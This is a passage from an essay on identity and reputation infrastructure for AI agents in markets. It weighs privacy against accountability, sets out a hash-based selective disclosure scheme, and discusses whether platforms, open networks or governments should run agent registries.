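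Hadfield and colleagues, who favour agent IDs, accept that central registries could expose sensitive information about agents and their principals. They want clear limits on what registries collect and who may use it. They also note that people who don't use agents may face the burden of proving to websites that they are human.

*Critique and Extension of the "IDs for AI Systems" proposal*, an online essay, raises a stronger objection: mass surveillance. It argues that an ID provider would have to know an agent's model, knowledge and task to confirm that the agent was safe, and would therefore learn about the illnesses, travel and relationships of the agent's user. The essay says that 93% of people live outside liberal democracies, and predicts that governments there will take control of the system. It proposes requiring IDs only for business and government agents. Personal agents would have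 at most a user ID and perhaps the model's version, and authorities would need a court order to obtain personal data.

The essay is right that a provider certifying an agent's safety might need a lot of information about it, but a credential can certify much less. When agent 4471 buys chips, the seller needs to know that a real company has authorised the purchase, and nobody has to read the agent's memory to confirm that. But even narrow credentials leave a record of who dealt with whom, and a government could demand it. Exempting personal agents would reduce the danger, but a swindler could then register a trading agent as a personal one.

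### What an agent can hide

Selective disclosure means that an agent can prove one fact from a credential without showing the others. One simple method uses the hashes that protect activity logs.

1. The issuer attaches a different random number to each fact about the agent, such as its owner, its spending limit and its permitted purchases. It hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes.
2. The agent sends a seller the signed list, together with its spending limit and the matching random number.
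3. The seller hashes these two and looks for the result on the list. If it is there, the issuer has vouched for the limit.

The seller learns nothing about the other facts, because the random numbers prevent it from finding them by hashing likely guesses. But if the agent shows the same signed list to two sellers, they can compare lists and recognise the agent. To prevent this, the agent needs a fresh credential for each seller or a more advanced proof that doesn't reveal the list. Even then, a seller may recognise a firm that is the only local buyer of a rare component.

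Hiding information also makes it harder to hold agents accountable.

| Arrangement | What it hides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One public name in each market | The agent's dealings in other markets | Warnings from those other markets |
| A different pseudonym for each partner | Which deals belong to the same agent | Shared complaints, unless the registry combines them |
| Selective disclosure | Facts that the agent chooses not to show | Checks that the partner didn't think to ask for |
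| An identity that only a legal process can reveal | The principal's name | A practical remedy for frauds too small to take to court |
| A name that the issuer signs blindly | The principal's name, even from the issuer | Any way to find the owner through the registry |

A market can combine several of these. For a small deal, a seller might ask only for proof that the agent has no unresolved complaints, and for a large one it might also require an identity that a court could reveal.

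### Who should run the registries

Platforms that handle payments have the best information for a reputation system. They know which sales took place, can refund buyers and can expel cheats. But they may favour their own agents, and they see every seller's prices. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan describes how a platform could let preferred agents make more requests, deliver their messages faster or secretly exempt them from its defences against bots. It could also refuse to let agents take their reputation elsewhere, much as a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp.

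Open networks avoid dependence on one company, and no operator can quietly erase a competitor. But so far, the ERC-8004 registry has received many reviews from accounts that appear to be linked. Its permanent public records also conflict with privacy and forgiveness, because feedback stays visible even after the reviewer withdraws it.

Governments can verify legal identities, require registries to hear appeals and punish collusion. They can also misuse a registry to monitor or exclude people. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting agents' access to payments and freezing accounts associated with rogue agents, though they warn that strict limits could drive agents to less regulated payment systems. A government could also use these powers against its critics.

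Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that private companies should build most of the infrastructure. Customers will want agents they can control and that deal well with others, so companies have a commercial reason to provide spending limits, communication protocols and reputation systems. Reducing risks to the economy as a whole is less likely to attract buyers, so the case for government involvement is stronger for emergency shutdown systems and for monitoring that combines data from many companies. In a precedent from finance, the US standardised its rules for halting stock trading only after the 1987 crash.

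He finds only one task that clearly needs governments: giving agents' protocols access to systems that verify official IDs. For security, fair treatment and compatibility, he recommends that governments monitor the market first. If companies fall short, governments could regulate them, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. He acknowledges that governments may lack the technical skill to build it, and that users may distrust what they build. He leaves aside regions with little digital access, which could struggle to use agents at all.

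His argument is more convincing for fraud than for collusion. Fraud drives customers away, so a platform has reason to prevent it, but collusion can raise the platform's income. A platform that takes a 5% commission earns $120 a week if the two connector sellers charge $12 and $130 if they charge $13, as long as customers buy the same amount. It could direct customers to cheaper sellers, which Keppo and colleagues note can destabilise collusion, but a platform that prefers the higher commission would need pressure from competitors or regulators to do so.

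International bodies could make registries in different countries compatible. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, backed by 54 governments. Biometric Update notes that technical experts can judge whether an authentication method works, but that what data registries may collect and how people can challenge restrictions are legal and social questions.

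A market could also divide the work between several organisations. One could verify who owns each agent, another could collect complaints under pseudonyms, and a third could hear appeals. No single organisation could then identify an agent's owner, read the agent's record and exclude the agent. This would give little protection where a government could order all three to combine their records.
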